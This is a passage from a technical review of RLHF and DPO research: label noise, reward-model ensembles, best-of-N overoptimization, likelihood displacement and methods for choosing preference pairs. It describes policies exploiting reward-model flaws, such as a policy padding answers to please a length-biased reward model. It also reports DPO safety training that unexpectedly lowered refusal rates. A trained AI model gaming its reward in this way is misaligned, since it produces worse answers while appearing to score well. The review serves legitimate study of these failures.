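All the pairs came from a single model, so the two responses in each pair probably had similar styles and weaknesses. Many public datasets mix responses from several models, some much better than others. Pairs with a larger quality gap give a clearer signal but lose more of it when the labels are wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* reports that, with noisy labels, DPO's ability to tell chosen from rejected responses fell more sharply on the HH_Golden dataset than on UltraFeedback, and attributes this to the larger quality gap in HH_Golden's pairs.

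DPO did worse with noisy labels in other tests than in those by Gao and colleagues. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped up to 30% of the labels in a 30,000-pair version of PKU-SafeRLHF and found ordinary DPO highly sensitive to this noise. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, response quality fell quickly under both DPO and SimPO, a similar method that needs no reference policy. Each paper proposes a replacement for DPO, so the researchers had some incentive to test DPO where it does badly. The smaller dataset in *CompassDPO* may also explain part of the difference.

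Win rates from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on the opponent. Gao and colleagues compare each policy with its own starting point, while *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* compares its policies with a policy trained on clean labels with ordinary DPO. A 55% win rate is a much better result in the second case.

Some evidence also suggests that the errors already in real datasets hurt policies. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the labels that contradicted a trained model's predictions, which were 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in the Reddit summaries. Policies trained with DPO on the changed labels beat the starting policy 55.7% and 60.2% of the time, respectively, more often than policies trained on the original labels did. This suggests that the reversals corrected more labels than they made wrong, although labels that match one model's predictions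 may also be easier for another model to learn.

Gao and colleagues' policy is tiny by current standards. The largest policy with a stated size in the experiments covered below has 8 billion parameters. Nobody seems to have published a comparable noise-rate curve for a model the size of today's leading chatbots, so it is unclear whether larger policies tolerate more noise.

### Smaller margins act like a larger penalty

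Label noise can weaken a policy even if the reward model still ranks every pair correctly. The best policy under PPO's KL penalty depends on exp(r/β), so the size of the reward relative to β matters.

Suppose the reference policy generates two responses equally often, and the better one has a true reward 2 higher. With a β of 0.5, the best policy generates the better response e⁴, or about 55, times as often as the other. If 30% of the labels are flipped at random, the ideal margin falls from 2 to 0.63, and the better response is only 3.5 times as likely. The flips don't change pairwise accuracy, but they have the same effect on the policy as training with clean labels and a penalty about three times larger, with β at about 1.6.

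DPO has the same β, and Gao and colleagues tried to reduce the harm by raising it, which strengthens the penalty. This made no difference or made things worse. The noise may already have been holding the policy too close to its starting point, in which case a stronger penalty would have held it even closer. More dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, was clearly harmful. Filtering out low-confidence pairs helped, except when the flips were uniformly random.

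Besides lowering β, developers can restore small margins by normalizing the rewards, such as by dividing them by their standard deviation. If noise shrinks every margin to 30% of its original size, the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor, so dividing by it cancels the effect. Some training methods do this automatically. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular alternative to PPO, usually scores a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average from each score, and divides by the standard deviation of the scores.

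Given enough data, normalization fully corrects the temperature scheme, because that scheme shrinks every reward gap by the same factor. It does not fully correct random flips, which shrink large gaps most. Normalization also enlarges everything else in the score. In Wu's experiments, the reward became more closely tied to length as the flip rate rose to 30%, so a developer who scales such rewards back up will also increase the bonus for long answers.

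Lowering β has a similar drawback, because it lets the policy drift toward responses on which the scores are least reliable.

### Choosing the best of many responses

Best-of-N has no KL penalty and ignores the size of the margins, so it shows the effect of ranking errors alone. Wu used it to test reward models trained on HH-RLHF with different flip rates. Google's Gemma-3n-E4B generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model picked the response it scored highest among the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. Wu then scored the picks with a reward model trained on the unflipped labels.

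Choosing with a clean reward model raised the score by 0.335. The gain shrank as the flip rate rose, and at 50% it was effectively zero, as if the responses had been picked at random. Yet the reward model's own scores for the chosen responses kept rising with N. Wu calls this an "illusion of optimization", but it is unavoidable, because the highest of 64 numbers is on average larger than the highest of two, even if all of them are random. A rising learned reward is therefore not evidence that responses are improving.

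The gold model is a weak standard because it was trained on the same dataset as the models it evaluated. If HH-RLHF's annotators favored long answers, the gold model probably also gives them higher scores, even when they are no better. The 0.335 is probably too high as well, because the clean reward model chose responses for a judge trained on the same labels. The result at 50% flips is more reliable, because labels that carry no information should not produce a gain under any reasonable judge.

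At lower flip rates, the size of the loss depends on the kind of errors the reward model makes. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the simplest case, in which the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Its formulas give the following results for best-of-N.

| Pairwise accuracy | Share of a perfect model's gain | Share of the apparent gain that is real |
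|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 90% |
| 80% | 81% | 65% |
| 70% | 59% | 35% |
| 60% | 31% | 10% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% |

A ten-point drop in accuracy removes 14 points of the possible gain at the top of the table and 31 at the bottom. A small drop can therefore matter on a dataset like HH-RLHF, where accuracy is already low. In Wu's experiment, flipping 30% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy from about 67% to 62.5%. By these formulas, that drop removes about a quarter of the best-of-N gain. If the measured accuracies are too low because a quarter of the test labels are wrong, the loss is still nearly a fifth.

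In this simple case, true quality never falls as N grows, but it rises more slowly than the learned reward. Overoptimization requires a different kind of error. Suppose a reward model ranks responses perfectly, except that one response in 1,000 is nonsense that it scores above everything else. A random pair contains such a response only 0.2% of the time, so pairwise accuracy falls by at most 0.2 percentage points. But the chance of selecting nonsense grows with N, from 6% of prompts with best-of-64 to 72% with best-of-1,280.

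Random label flips seem to produce errors of this kind, at least in small models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained reward models of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 46,000 pairs. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels, and the researchers reversed 25% of them to imitate human disagreement. They then used best-of-N with up to 12,500 responses per prompt from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. With clean labels, they found it difficult to observe overoptimization even at N = 12,500, but with 25% of labels flipped, the gold score rose and then fell as N increased.

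This result seems to conflict with Wu's finding that random flips made a reward model less confident without making it confidently wrong more often. The difference may come from training, since Coste and colleagues made five passes over their data and Wu made one, and more passes give a network more opportunity to memorize wrong labels. Coste and colleagues also searched through far more responses. Errors too rare to show up in a test set of ordinary pairs, or in a choice among 64 responses, can determine which of 12,500 is chosen.

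### Ensembles of reward models

Coste and colleagues wanted to know whether several reward models could cover for one another's mistakes. They trained five on the same labels with different random seeds, which changed the order of the data and the starting weights of the final layer. They then combined the five scores R₁ to R₅ in three ways:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_i R_i \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i \qquad R_{\text{uncertainty}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\text{Var}(R_i)$$

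The worst-case ensemble takes the lowest score, and the uncertainty-weighted one subtracts a penalty, set by λ, for disagreement among the models.

Suppose four of the five models give a bad response a score of 2, but the fifth has a flaw and gives it 7. All five give a better response 2.5. The mean ensemble ranks the bad response higher, at 3 to 2.5. The worst-case ensemble gives the bad response 2, and the uncertainty-weighted ensemble, which subtracts λ times the variance from the mean, gives it 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 when λ is 0.5, so both rank the better response higher.

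The best-of-N results with 44-million-parameter reward models are consistent with this. With 25% of labels flipped, the mean ensemble still overoptimized, while the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted ensembles did not. All three ended with higher gold scores than single reward models did on average, by up to about 75% with flipped labels and about 30% with clean ones. Coste and colleagues got similar benefits from the ensembles when they raised the flip rate to 35%.

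The win rates against single reward models put the 75% in perspective. This table covers the runs with 25% flips.

| Reward model size | Method | Mean ensemble wins | Uncertainty-weighted ensemble wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-N | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 44 million | Best-of-N | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-N | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 7 million | PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

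In best-of-N, averaging the five reward models provided most of the benefit, and penalizing their disagreement added little. The penalty helped more in PPO, perhaps because PPO changes the policy and can steer it toward a flaw in one of the models. When PPO trained against the models' mean reward, their disagreement rose to about 2.5 times its initial level. With the penalty, it rose by only about 20%.

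No ensemble completely prevented overoptimization in PPO without a KL penalty. With the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted ensembles, a small penalty (β = 0.01) was enough to prevent it and barely lowered the policy's final score. A single reward model required a β of 0.2, which lowered the score noticeably.

One sample response shows what overoptimization can look like. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained with PPO against a single reward model named the right one, then kept repeating that it was a major hub. Coste and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned to favor long answers regardless of their content.

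Random flips are a favorable test for ensembles because models with different seeds may generalize from accidental errors in different ways, and their disagreement then exposes the mistake. But if annotators consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, all five models will learn that preference, and neither the minimum nor the variance of their scores will reveal a problem. Coste and colleagues also used small models and a single dataset, and they name larger models and other datasets as the obvious next step.

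### Whether accuracy predicts a good policy

The most direct way to judge a reward model is to train a policy with it and evaluate the policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) points out that doing this for every candidate is prohibitively expensive, so developers mostly rely on pairwise accuracy.

Wen and colleagues tested how well that works when reward models differ in label noise. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on a mixture of eight public datasets, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 combinations. They optimized an 8-billion-parameter policy against each reward model, using best-of-1,280 or PPO without a KL penalty. They measured success as the improvement in gold reward from using the substitute, divided by the improvement from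 using the gold model itself.

Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this measure for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues also scored the most accurate of the nine substitutes, giving it 1 point if it produced the best policy, ½ for the second best, ⅓ for the third, and so on. It averaged 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO, while a random choice would average 0.31. Accuracy therefore helps predict policy quality, but reward models with similar accuracy often led to policies of quite different quality.

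These correlations probably make accuracy look more useful than it is, because widely varying flip rates produce reward models with clearly different accuracies. When Wen and colleagues varied the amount of training data instead, the correlation was much lower, possibly because the models were so similar in accuracy. Developers choosing between two good reward models are closer to this second situation. Similarly, among the small reward models that Coste and colleagues trained on clean labels, the one with the worst validation loss did not overoptimize in best-of-N, while others with better losses did.

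How well a reward model's accuracy predicts policy performance also depends on which pairs are in the accuracy test. For best-of-N, accuracy was most predictive on pairs of a middling response and a poor one. For PPO, it was most predictive on pairs of a very good response and a middling one. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO moves the policy further toward high-scoring responses, so it depends more on the reward model's accuracy there. Random flips compress large margins, which is therefore especially worrying for PPO.

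Expected calibration error was nearly useless as a predictor, with rank correlations of 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO. This is another reason not to draw conclusions from the apparent improvement in calibration that Shen and colleagues saw with flipped labels.

Wen and colleagues also varied the KL penalty in PPO. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality rose from 0.48 without a penalty to 0.67 with a β of 0.05, then fell to 0.63 at 0.1. They argue that a moderate penalty makes PPO more stable and therefore more predictable. But their main experiment, with the same reward models and no penalty, gave 0.61 rather than 0.48. Because these two measurements of the same setting differ by 0.13, the rise of 0.19 is only weak evidence that the penalty has an effect.

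*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* offers an explanation for the weaker correlation in PPO: closely bunched scores slow training, however accurate they are. The lower bound on the time needed to reach a given improvement is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance of the scores on the policy's usual responses, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the bound tenfold. For best-of-N, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

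The paper's experiments used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, with the public reward model ArmoRM as the gold standard. The researchers trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, and normalized all the rewards to the same scale. They also built an artificial reward model that ranked every response correctly but gave the responses very similar scores. The table shows four of the reward models they compared.

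| Reward model | Variance on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback responses only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Artificial, with perfect ranking | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The policy trained on the artificial reward model improved significantly more slowly than policies trained on much less accurate reward models. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the learned reward models even raised the gold score faster than training on the gold model. This advantage was temporary, because with longer training the gold score levels off sooner under a learned reward model and may start to fall.

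After one pass, the improvement in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation doesn't show that accuracy is harmful, because the results come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance raised its own reward the most but not the gold reward, because it was inaccurate.

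The researchers did not flip any labels, so the link to label noise is indirect. Flips reduce the variance of the scores, which should slow training unless the scores are rescaled. With normalization, the effect on training depends only on how widely scores vary among the policy's own responses relative to the overall spread. Random flips might increase that ratio, because they shrink the largest gaps most. An experiment that varied the flip rate and tracked the ratio during training could settle the question, but none seems to exist.

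The two papers reached different results about which responses to use in an accuracy test, but their reward models also varied in different ways. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing on the policy's own responses, while *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* found that reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on the policy's responses trained poor policies. Wen and colleagues varied only the flip rate, and a higher rate probably lowers accuracy on every kind of response together. The other experiment varied the source of the training pairs, so a reward model could be accurate on one kind of response and inaccurate on another. A developer worried only about noisy labels can probably test on either the policy's responses or other responses.

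*RewardBench 2* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about benchmark scores in general. They are a good guide to choosing a reward model for best-of-N, while for PPO a high score is necessary but not sufficient. For PPO, the paper advises developers to copy the top-scoring reward model's training recipe in their own setup rather than download the model.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) tested two variants of a DPO method that adjusts the target margin to the strength of each preference. As the researchers added label noise, one variant's accuracy on test pairs rose slightly while its win rate tended to fall, so accuracy alone would have made the noisier labels look better. The researchers suggest that the noise kept the model from overfitting to weak preferences.

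## Reward models and policies trained on similar responses

In theory, a reward model learns little from two nearly identical responses. DPO changes the probabilities of the responses themselves, and on some similar pairs it also makes the chosen response less likely than it was before training. Researchers have studied these two problems separately and with different measures of similarity, which explains much of the apparent disagreement between their results.

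### Dissimilar pairs against a random sample

Shen and colleagues tested whether dissimilar responses make better training data for a reward model. They compared reward models trained on pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.8 with the same models trained on random samples of equal size. Training on the dissimilar pairs often made the 350-million-parameter OPT model more accurate on held-out pairs, but it made little difference for models with a billion parameters or more.

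They offer two explanations. The embedding model behind the similarity scores has at most 33 million parameters, so its vectors may miss differences that a much larger reward model can use. Alternatively, the value of a pair may depend on the language model that the reward model started from. Both could be true. For example, the 0.8 threshold probably excludes two egg answers that differ only in the number of minutes. Excluding them doesn't hurt a small model that can't learn which cooking time is right, but a larger model loses a useful pair.

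The comparison could also easily have missed an effect, because a random sample already contains many dissimilar pairs. Suppose 70% of a dataset falls below the similarity threshold. Even if the other 30% contributed nothing to training, replacing them with dissimilar pairs would be like making the dataset 43% larger, or about half a doubling. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where extra data helped most, a full doubling raised accuracy by 2.4–4.7%. Replacing the similar pairs would therefore raise accuracy by perhaps 1–2%, and by less for the larger models, which benefited less from extra data.

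### Pairs close in quality

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, tested responses that were close in quality rather than in wording. (The same three researchers later derived the information formula for preference pairs.) Six language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters answered prompts from HH-RLHF, and public gold reward models simulated the annotators. The label errors followed the temperature scheme, so a pair with a gold reward gap of D received the correct label with probability σ(βD), where β is one divided by the temperature. (This β has nothing to do with the KL penalty.)

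The reward models were small networks or sets of decision trees that took a fixed embedding of the prompt and response as input. Sun and colleagues used each one to pick the best of 500 responses and measured how much the gold reward rose.

In one experiment, researchers ranked ten responses to each prompt by gold reward and paired the middle two to get responses of similar quality. For comparison, they also paired the best response with the worst. Reward models trained on the similar pairs often failed to raise the gold reward at all.

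If the rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the middle two responses are about 0.25 apart on average, and the best and worst are about 3.1 apart. With β at 1, the simulated annotator mislabels about 44% of the middle pairs and 6% of the extreme ones. A pair with a gap of 3.1 carries about 26 times as much information as one with a gap of 0.25. The middle pairs therefore had noisy labels and carried little information, and the experiment doesn't separate these two causes. Its result also doesn't conflict with the weak effect that Shen and colleagues found, because two responses with middling rewards can have completely different wording.

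In another experiment, Sun and colleagues raised β from 0.5 to 10, which lowered the share of wrong labels from 38% to 5%. They compared the usual Bradley-Terry reward model with a classifier that learns to predict whether an individual response won its comparison and uses the log-odds as a reward. With 40,000 labels, the Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but the classifier's performance fell less as errors became more common. With β fixed at 1, the classifier did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 labels. These results may not carry over to full reward models, which can adjust their internal features during training.

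### Comparing answers to different prompts

Sun and colleagues propose comparing answers to different prompts when answers to the same prompt are too close in quality. For example, an annotator might judge whether an answer about eggs responds to its prompt better than a poem responds to a different prompt. Some prompts get better answers than others, so these pairs differ more in quality on average and their labels are more reliable.

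For example, suppose rewards vary with a standard deviation of 1 among answers to the same prompt, and the average reward also varies with a standard deviation of 1 from prompt to prompt. The reward gap then has a variance of 2 for two answers to the same prompt and 4 for answers to different prompts. When β is 1, the share of correct labels rises from 72.5% to 77.8%. Sun and colleagues report both percentages but match them to the variance of a single answer's reward. Under their formula, the percentages correspond to the variance of the gap, which is twice as large.

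They prove that cross-prompt comparisons improve average label accuracy whenever the rewards for each prompt follow a symmetric distribution with a single peak and the gain in accuracy from a wider reward gap gradually levels off. In their experiments, cross-prompt comparisons also produced better reward models than ordinary pairs. The benefit was largest when the ordinary pairs came from the middle of the ranking and smaller when they consisted of the best and worst responses, though even then cross-prompt comparisons did no obvious harm.

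Sun and colleagues argue that ordinary datasets need this remedy, because randomly chosen pairs had an average reward gap similar to that of the middle-ranked pairs. This is surprising because, if rewards were normally distributed, the average gap for a random pair would be 1.13 standard deviations, more than four times the gap between the middle two of ten responses. The rewards may have had an unusual distribution, but the claim needs checking on other data before a developer relies on it.

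A reward model trained only on same-prompt pairs has no fixed scale across prompts, so if the gold models were trained this way, their cross-prompt labels may partly reflect the topic of the prompt. A reward model could match such labels better by learning which topics score highly, but this wouldn't help it choose between answers to the same prompt. The best-of-500 results still improved, and they avoid this problem because they only involve answers to the same prompt. However, no human annotators took part, and people may find it much harder than a gold model does to compare an egg recipe with a poem.

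### How DPO can make the chosen response less likely

The DPO loss can fall even as the chosen response becomes less likely. Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be better or worse.

This can happen when the two responses in a pair differ by a single word. For example, the chosen response might be "The total is 75 apples" and the rejected one "The total is 76 apples".

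1. The words "The total is" have the same probability in both responses, so they cancel out of the loss. If training makes them less likely, the loss doesn't change.
2. At the number, DPO makes "75" more likely and "76" less likely, as intended.
3. The word "apples" then follows both numbers. DPO tries to make it more likely after "75" and less likely after "76".

Training pushes the probability of "apples" up after "75" and down after "76", and the strength of each push is proportional to one minus the word's current probability. If that probability is 95% after "75" and 80% after "76", the upward push is proportional to 0.05 and the downward push to 0.20. The model's internal vectors are nearly the same in both contexts, so the pushes act on nearly the same parameters. Because the downward push is larger, "apples" becomes less likely in both responses. In a long solution with one wrong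 digit, hundreds of later words can each lose a little probability, while only the correct digit becomes more likely.

*Smaug* (2024) reports that displacement occurs when developers fine-tune on common datasets, especially those with a low edit distance between the two responses. The paper introduces a modified loss, DPO-Positive, to prevent it. This loss outperformed DPO on a wide variety of datasets, including some with high edit distances.

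### Preferring "No" to "Never" can produce "Yes"

Displacement can occur even with one-word responses. In each run, Razin and colleagues trained a model on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, with one word as the chosen answer and another as the rejected one. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

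| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen word | Words that gained probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 85% → 1% | "Yes", "No" with a leading space |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 65% → 44% | "yes", "Yeah", other forms of "no" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 98% → 39% | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other forms of "sure" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 99% → 3% | Other forms of "yes" |

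The last row shows the largest fall in probability, but the fall is harmless because the probability went to words with the same meaning. The damage in the other rows comes from the vectors the model uses to represent words. At each position, the model computes a hidden vector from the text so far and scores each word by the dot product of that vector with the word's own vector. DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's vector.

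In a simplified example, word vectors have two coordinates, one for how negative a word is and one for how mild. "No" is (1, 1), "Never" is (2, 0) and "Yes" is (−1, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, 1). The negativity they share mostly cancels, and the difference points toward being less negative. Moving the hidden vector by this amount changes the score of "No" by 0, "Never" by −2 and "Yes" by +2. If the model started with probabilities of 80% for "No", 15% for "Never" and 5% for "Yes", they become 67%, 2% and 31%. DPO has made "No" more likely relative to "Never", but both lost probability to "Yes".

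This example keeps the word vectors fixed. In real training they also change, which raises the chosen word's score, so displacement depends on which effect is stronger.

### A similarity score that predicts displacement

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues' analysis leads to the CHES score, a · b − a · a, where a and b are the summed hidden vectors of the chosen and rejected responses. Training raises the chosen response's probability directly, with a strength related to a · a, but making the rejected response less likely also lowers the chosen response's probability, with a strength related to a · b. If a is (3, 1) and b is (3, 2), the score is 11 − 10 = 1, so the lowering effect is stronger. If b is instead (1, −1), the score is 2 − 10 = −8, so the raising effect is stronger.

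The exact expression gives each pair of positions in the text its own weight, between −2 and 2. These weights were mostly positive in the models and datasets examined, so the score replaces them all with 1. The derivation also treats the hidden vectors as free parameters and assumes very small training steps, so the score is only a heuristic for real networks.

It nevertheless worked well in tests. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score and trained models with DPO on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. In every model, the higher a group's scores, the more the log-probability of its chosen responses fell (or the less it rose). Training on the groups with the lowest scores made the chosen responses more likely. Results on AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset, were similar.

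Edit distance did not predict displacement in the same experiment, although *Smaug* links the two. Both results may be right, because *Smaug* compares whole datasets and Razin and colleagues compare pairs within a dataset. UltraFeedback mostly pairs free-form answers from different models, so even its closest pairs may differ in many words. The argument about "apples" applies to pairs that differ in one or two words, and UltraFeedback probably has few of those.

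A longer rejected response usually has a higher CHES score, because almost all the dot products between hidden vectors were positive. A high score may therefore partly reflect a difference in length rather than similarity in the ordinary sense. Razin and colleagues adjusted the score for length before using it as a filter.

### Safety training that made models less safe

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could undermine safety training. They had Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, both already trained to follow instructions, each write two answers to every unsafe prompt in a set from SORRY-Bench, which tests whether models refuse such requests. They labeled refusals as better than compliant answers. When both answers were refusals or both were compliant, they used a reward model to pick the better one. Over 70% of the pairs were two refusals.

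Although the only goal of the training was to make the models refuse, DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The drops on test prompts were similar.

Wrong labels don't explain the damage, since Razin and colleagues got similar results when they chose the winner at random in pairs where both responses were of the same type. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs without a refusal, also lowered refusal rates. Training on two refusals that differ in one polite phrase can therefore harm a policy whichever one the annotator prefers, much as training on the pair "No" and "Never" can make "Yes" more likely.

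The researchers then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rate more than training on all the pairs with an extra loss term that directly rewards making the chosen response more likely. The filter worked about as well when they kept up to 15% of pairs, but beyond that, refusal rates fell again. So the method discards at least 85% of this dataset, which could leave too few pairs to train on where they are scarce.

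Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have lower similarity scores, so the filter kept them more often. These pairs also differ clearly in quality. A simple rule that dropped pairs where both responses refused or both complied might have worked nearly as well. The experiment doesn't show whether similar hidden vectors or similar quality is the better reason to discard a pair.

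This setting is also unusually dangerous, because the most likely alternative to a refusal is compliance. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often harmless there.

### The case for close pairs

Training can also suffer when the two responses in a pair differ too much. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on grade-school math problems, using human solutions as the chosen responses and the model's own as the rejected ones. Accuracy fell from 23.9% to 18.2%. The human solutions contained more digits, and the model learned to write more digits too, often in repetitive and meaningless calculations.

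In a second experiment, the preferred response always came from Gemma 2 9B and the rejected one from the weaker Mistral 7B. After DPO training, five of the ten tokens whose frequency had risen most in Llama 2's responses were emoji. The two sources differed consistently in style, and Llama 2 learned the preferred style along with any improvement in quality.

The distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM) is designed to find pairs with a large quality difference and few other differences:

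$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(\Delta r)-0.5}{\Delta e+\Delta p+1}$$

Here Δr is the reward margin, Δe is the edit distance in tokens (words or parts of words), and Δp is the absolute difference between the log-probabilities that the untrained policy gives the two responses. A pair with a margin of 0.04, an edit distance of 400 and a log-probability difference of 99 has a DCRM of 0.01/500, or 0.00002. A second pair with the same margin but an edit distance of 150 and a log-probability difference of 49 has a DCRM of 0.01/200, or 0.00005. A margin of 0.04 is large here because the paper's reward model, ArmoRM, gives scores in a narrow range.

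Huang and Goyal built several datasets from 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts and used them to train Llama 2 7B with DPO. They used GPT-4o-mini to compare the model's responses with those of an older version of GPT-4. Without DPO training, the model's length-adjusted win rate was 12.6%.

| Source and labels of the two responses | Edit distance | Reward margin | DCRM × 100,000 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
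| Both from the policy, labeled by ArmoRM | 427 | 0.028 | 4.54 | 22.4% |
| Both from Gemma, labeled by ArmoRM | 370 | 0.017 | 2.87 | 15.9% |
| Both from Mistral, labeled by ArmoRM | 526 | 0.021 | 1.59 | 15.5% |
| One from each, labeled by ArmoRM | 542 | 0.020 | 1.13 | 14.1% |
| One from each, Gemma always chosen | 542 | 0.010 | 0.43 | 13.3% |

(DCRM is an average over individual pairs, so it doesn't follow from the other averages.)

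The datasets rank in the same order by DCRM as by win rate, but the comparison has two flaws. For the first three datasets, Huang and Goyal sampled five responses per prompt and kept the pair with the largest margin, while the other datasets had only one response from each model. The policy's own responses may also be better training data for reasons unrelated to DCRM.

The smaller Llama 3.2 1B was an exception. It reached a win rate of 27.8% when trained on responses from Llama 3 8B and 22.8% when trained on its own, even though its own had about twice the DCRM. Across all the datasets, DCRM predicted the improvement in win rate only slightly better than one of its components, the log-probability difference. Their correlations with the improvement were 0.59 and −0.55, compared with 0.43 for the reward margin. On two other chat benchmarks, DCRM's correlations were 0.49 and 0.20.

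Huang and Goyal also say that training a policy on pairs in which Gemma's response is always the chosen one makes it worse than no training. Their evidence for Llama 3.2 1B is inconsistent. The paper gives the trained model's win rate as 10.3% in one place and 17.8% in another, and only the first is below the untrained model's 14.2%.

### Choosing pairs by DCRM

A better test of DCRM is to choose different pairs from the same responses. Huang and Goyal did this with five responses from each of two models, pairing one response from each model. They selected either the pair with the largest reward margin or the pair with the highest DCRM, so the two methods differed only in whether they took distance into account.

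| Policy | Untrained | One response per model | Largest margin | Highest DCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12.6% | 14.1% | 16.2% | 16.8% |
| Gemma 2B | 16.1% | 22.4% | 24.4% | 26.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.2% | 20.0% | 21.7% | 24.5% |

Taking distance into account, as DCRM does, added 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points to the win rate. Most of the total improvement over the untrained policies came from training on pairs with reliable quality differences.

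Choosing pairs of responses only for their closeness helped little. When Huang and Goyal chose pairs from Llama 2's own responses by DCRM, the win rate was 22.4%. When they ignored the reward margin and took the closest pair, it was 14.8%, barely above the untrained policy. When they ignored the edit distance instead, it was 24.0%, but scores on the other two benchmarks were lower than with DCRM. Llama 2's responses were probably so similar that distance hardly mattered. The log-probability difference also had little influence for this policy, because it averaged 32 while the edit distance averaged 427.

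To check what the policies had learned, Huang and Goyal asked GPT-4o-mini for the three most prominent differences between the two responses in a sample of pairs. Relevant improvements, such as greater helpfulness or truthfulness, made up 42% of the differences in the training pairs from Llama 2 itself and 36% in the pairs in which Gemma always won. The gap was wider when they compared each policy's responses before and after training, with 30% for the policy trained on Llama 2's own pairs and 19% for the other. This supports the idea that irrelevant differences distract a policy, although it relies on GPT-4o-mini's judgment of which differences are relevant.

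### Minimal edits and the risk of displacement

The most direct way to get pairs of similar responses with a clear quality difference is to create them. Huang and Goyal describe an approach from *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck et al., 2024), in which a stronger language model revises a response and the revision becomes the chosen one. The revision can fix a mistake while keeping most of the original wording, so the two responses should differ less in style than answers from separate models. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also found that pairs taken directly from a stronger and a weaker model gave disappointing results. The main drawback is that revision requires a stronger model.

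Minimal edits seem to make likelihood displacement more likely. DCRM favors close pairs, while the CHES filter discards pairs whose hidden vectors are too similar, but their experiments used quite different data. The pairs that DCRM selected from Llama 2's responses still had an average edit distance of 370 tokens, far more than two answers that differ in one digit. The CHES filter favored pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer, which DCRM would also tend to favor because the two answers differ greatly in quality. Both methods would generally reject a pair of nearly identical refusals.

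The evidence still conflicts on long responses that differ only in a small correction. Such a pair can have a very high DCRM, but DPO may lower the probability of everything after the correction. Whether that matters depends on which outputs become more likely instead. Huang and Goyal measured the quality of new responses, while Razin and colleagues measured the probability of the chosen ones. A policy can improve on the first measure and decline on the second. A developer who trains on minimal edits should therefore track the log-probability of the chosen responses and, if it falls, read samples of the policy's output.

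A developer could also train a separate reward model on the minimally edited pairs. Raising one response's score relative to another's doesn't shift probability to a third response, because the scores aren't probabilities. But no experiment covered here trained both a reward model and a DPO policy on the same minimally edited pairs, so it is unclear how much a developer would gain by switching from DPO.

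## Trials of filtering, relabelling and choosing pairs

A developer who suspects that many labels are wrong can drop the suspicious pairs, reverse their labels or give them less weight. Developers can also choose better pairs before anyone labels them. Researchers have tried all of these methods, usually with some benefit, but some trials don't rule out other explanations for the improvement.

### What an imperfect filter can gain

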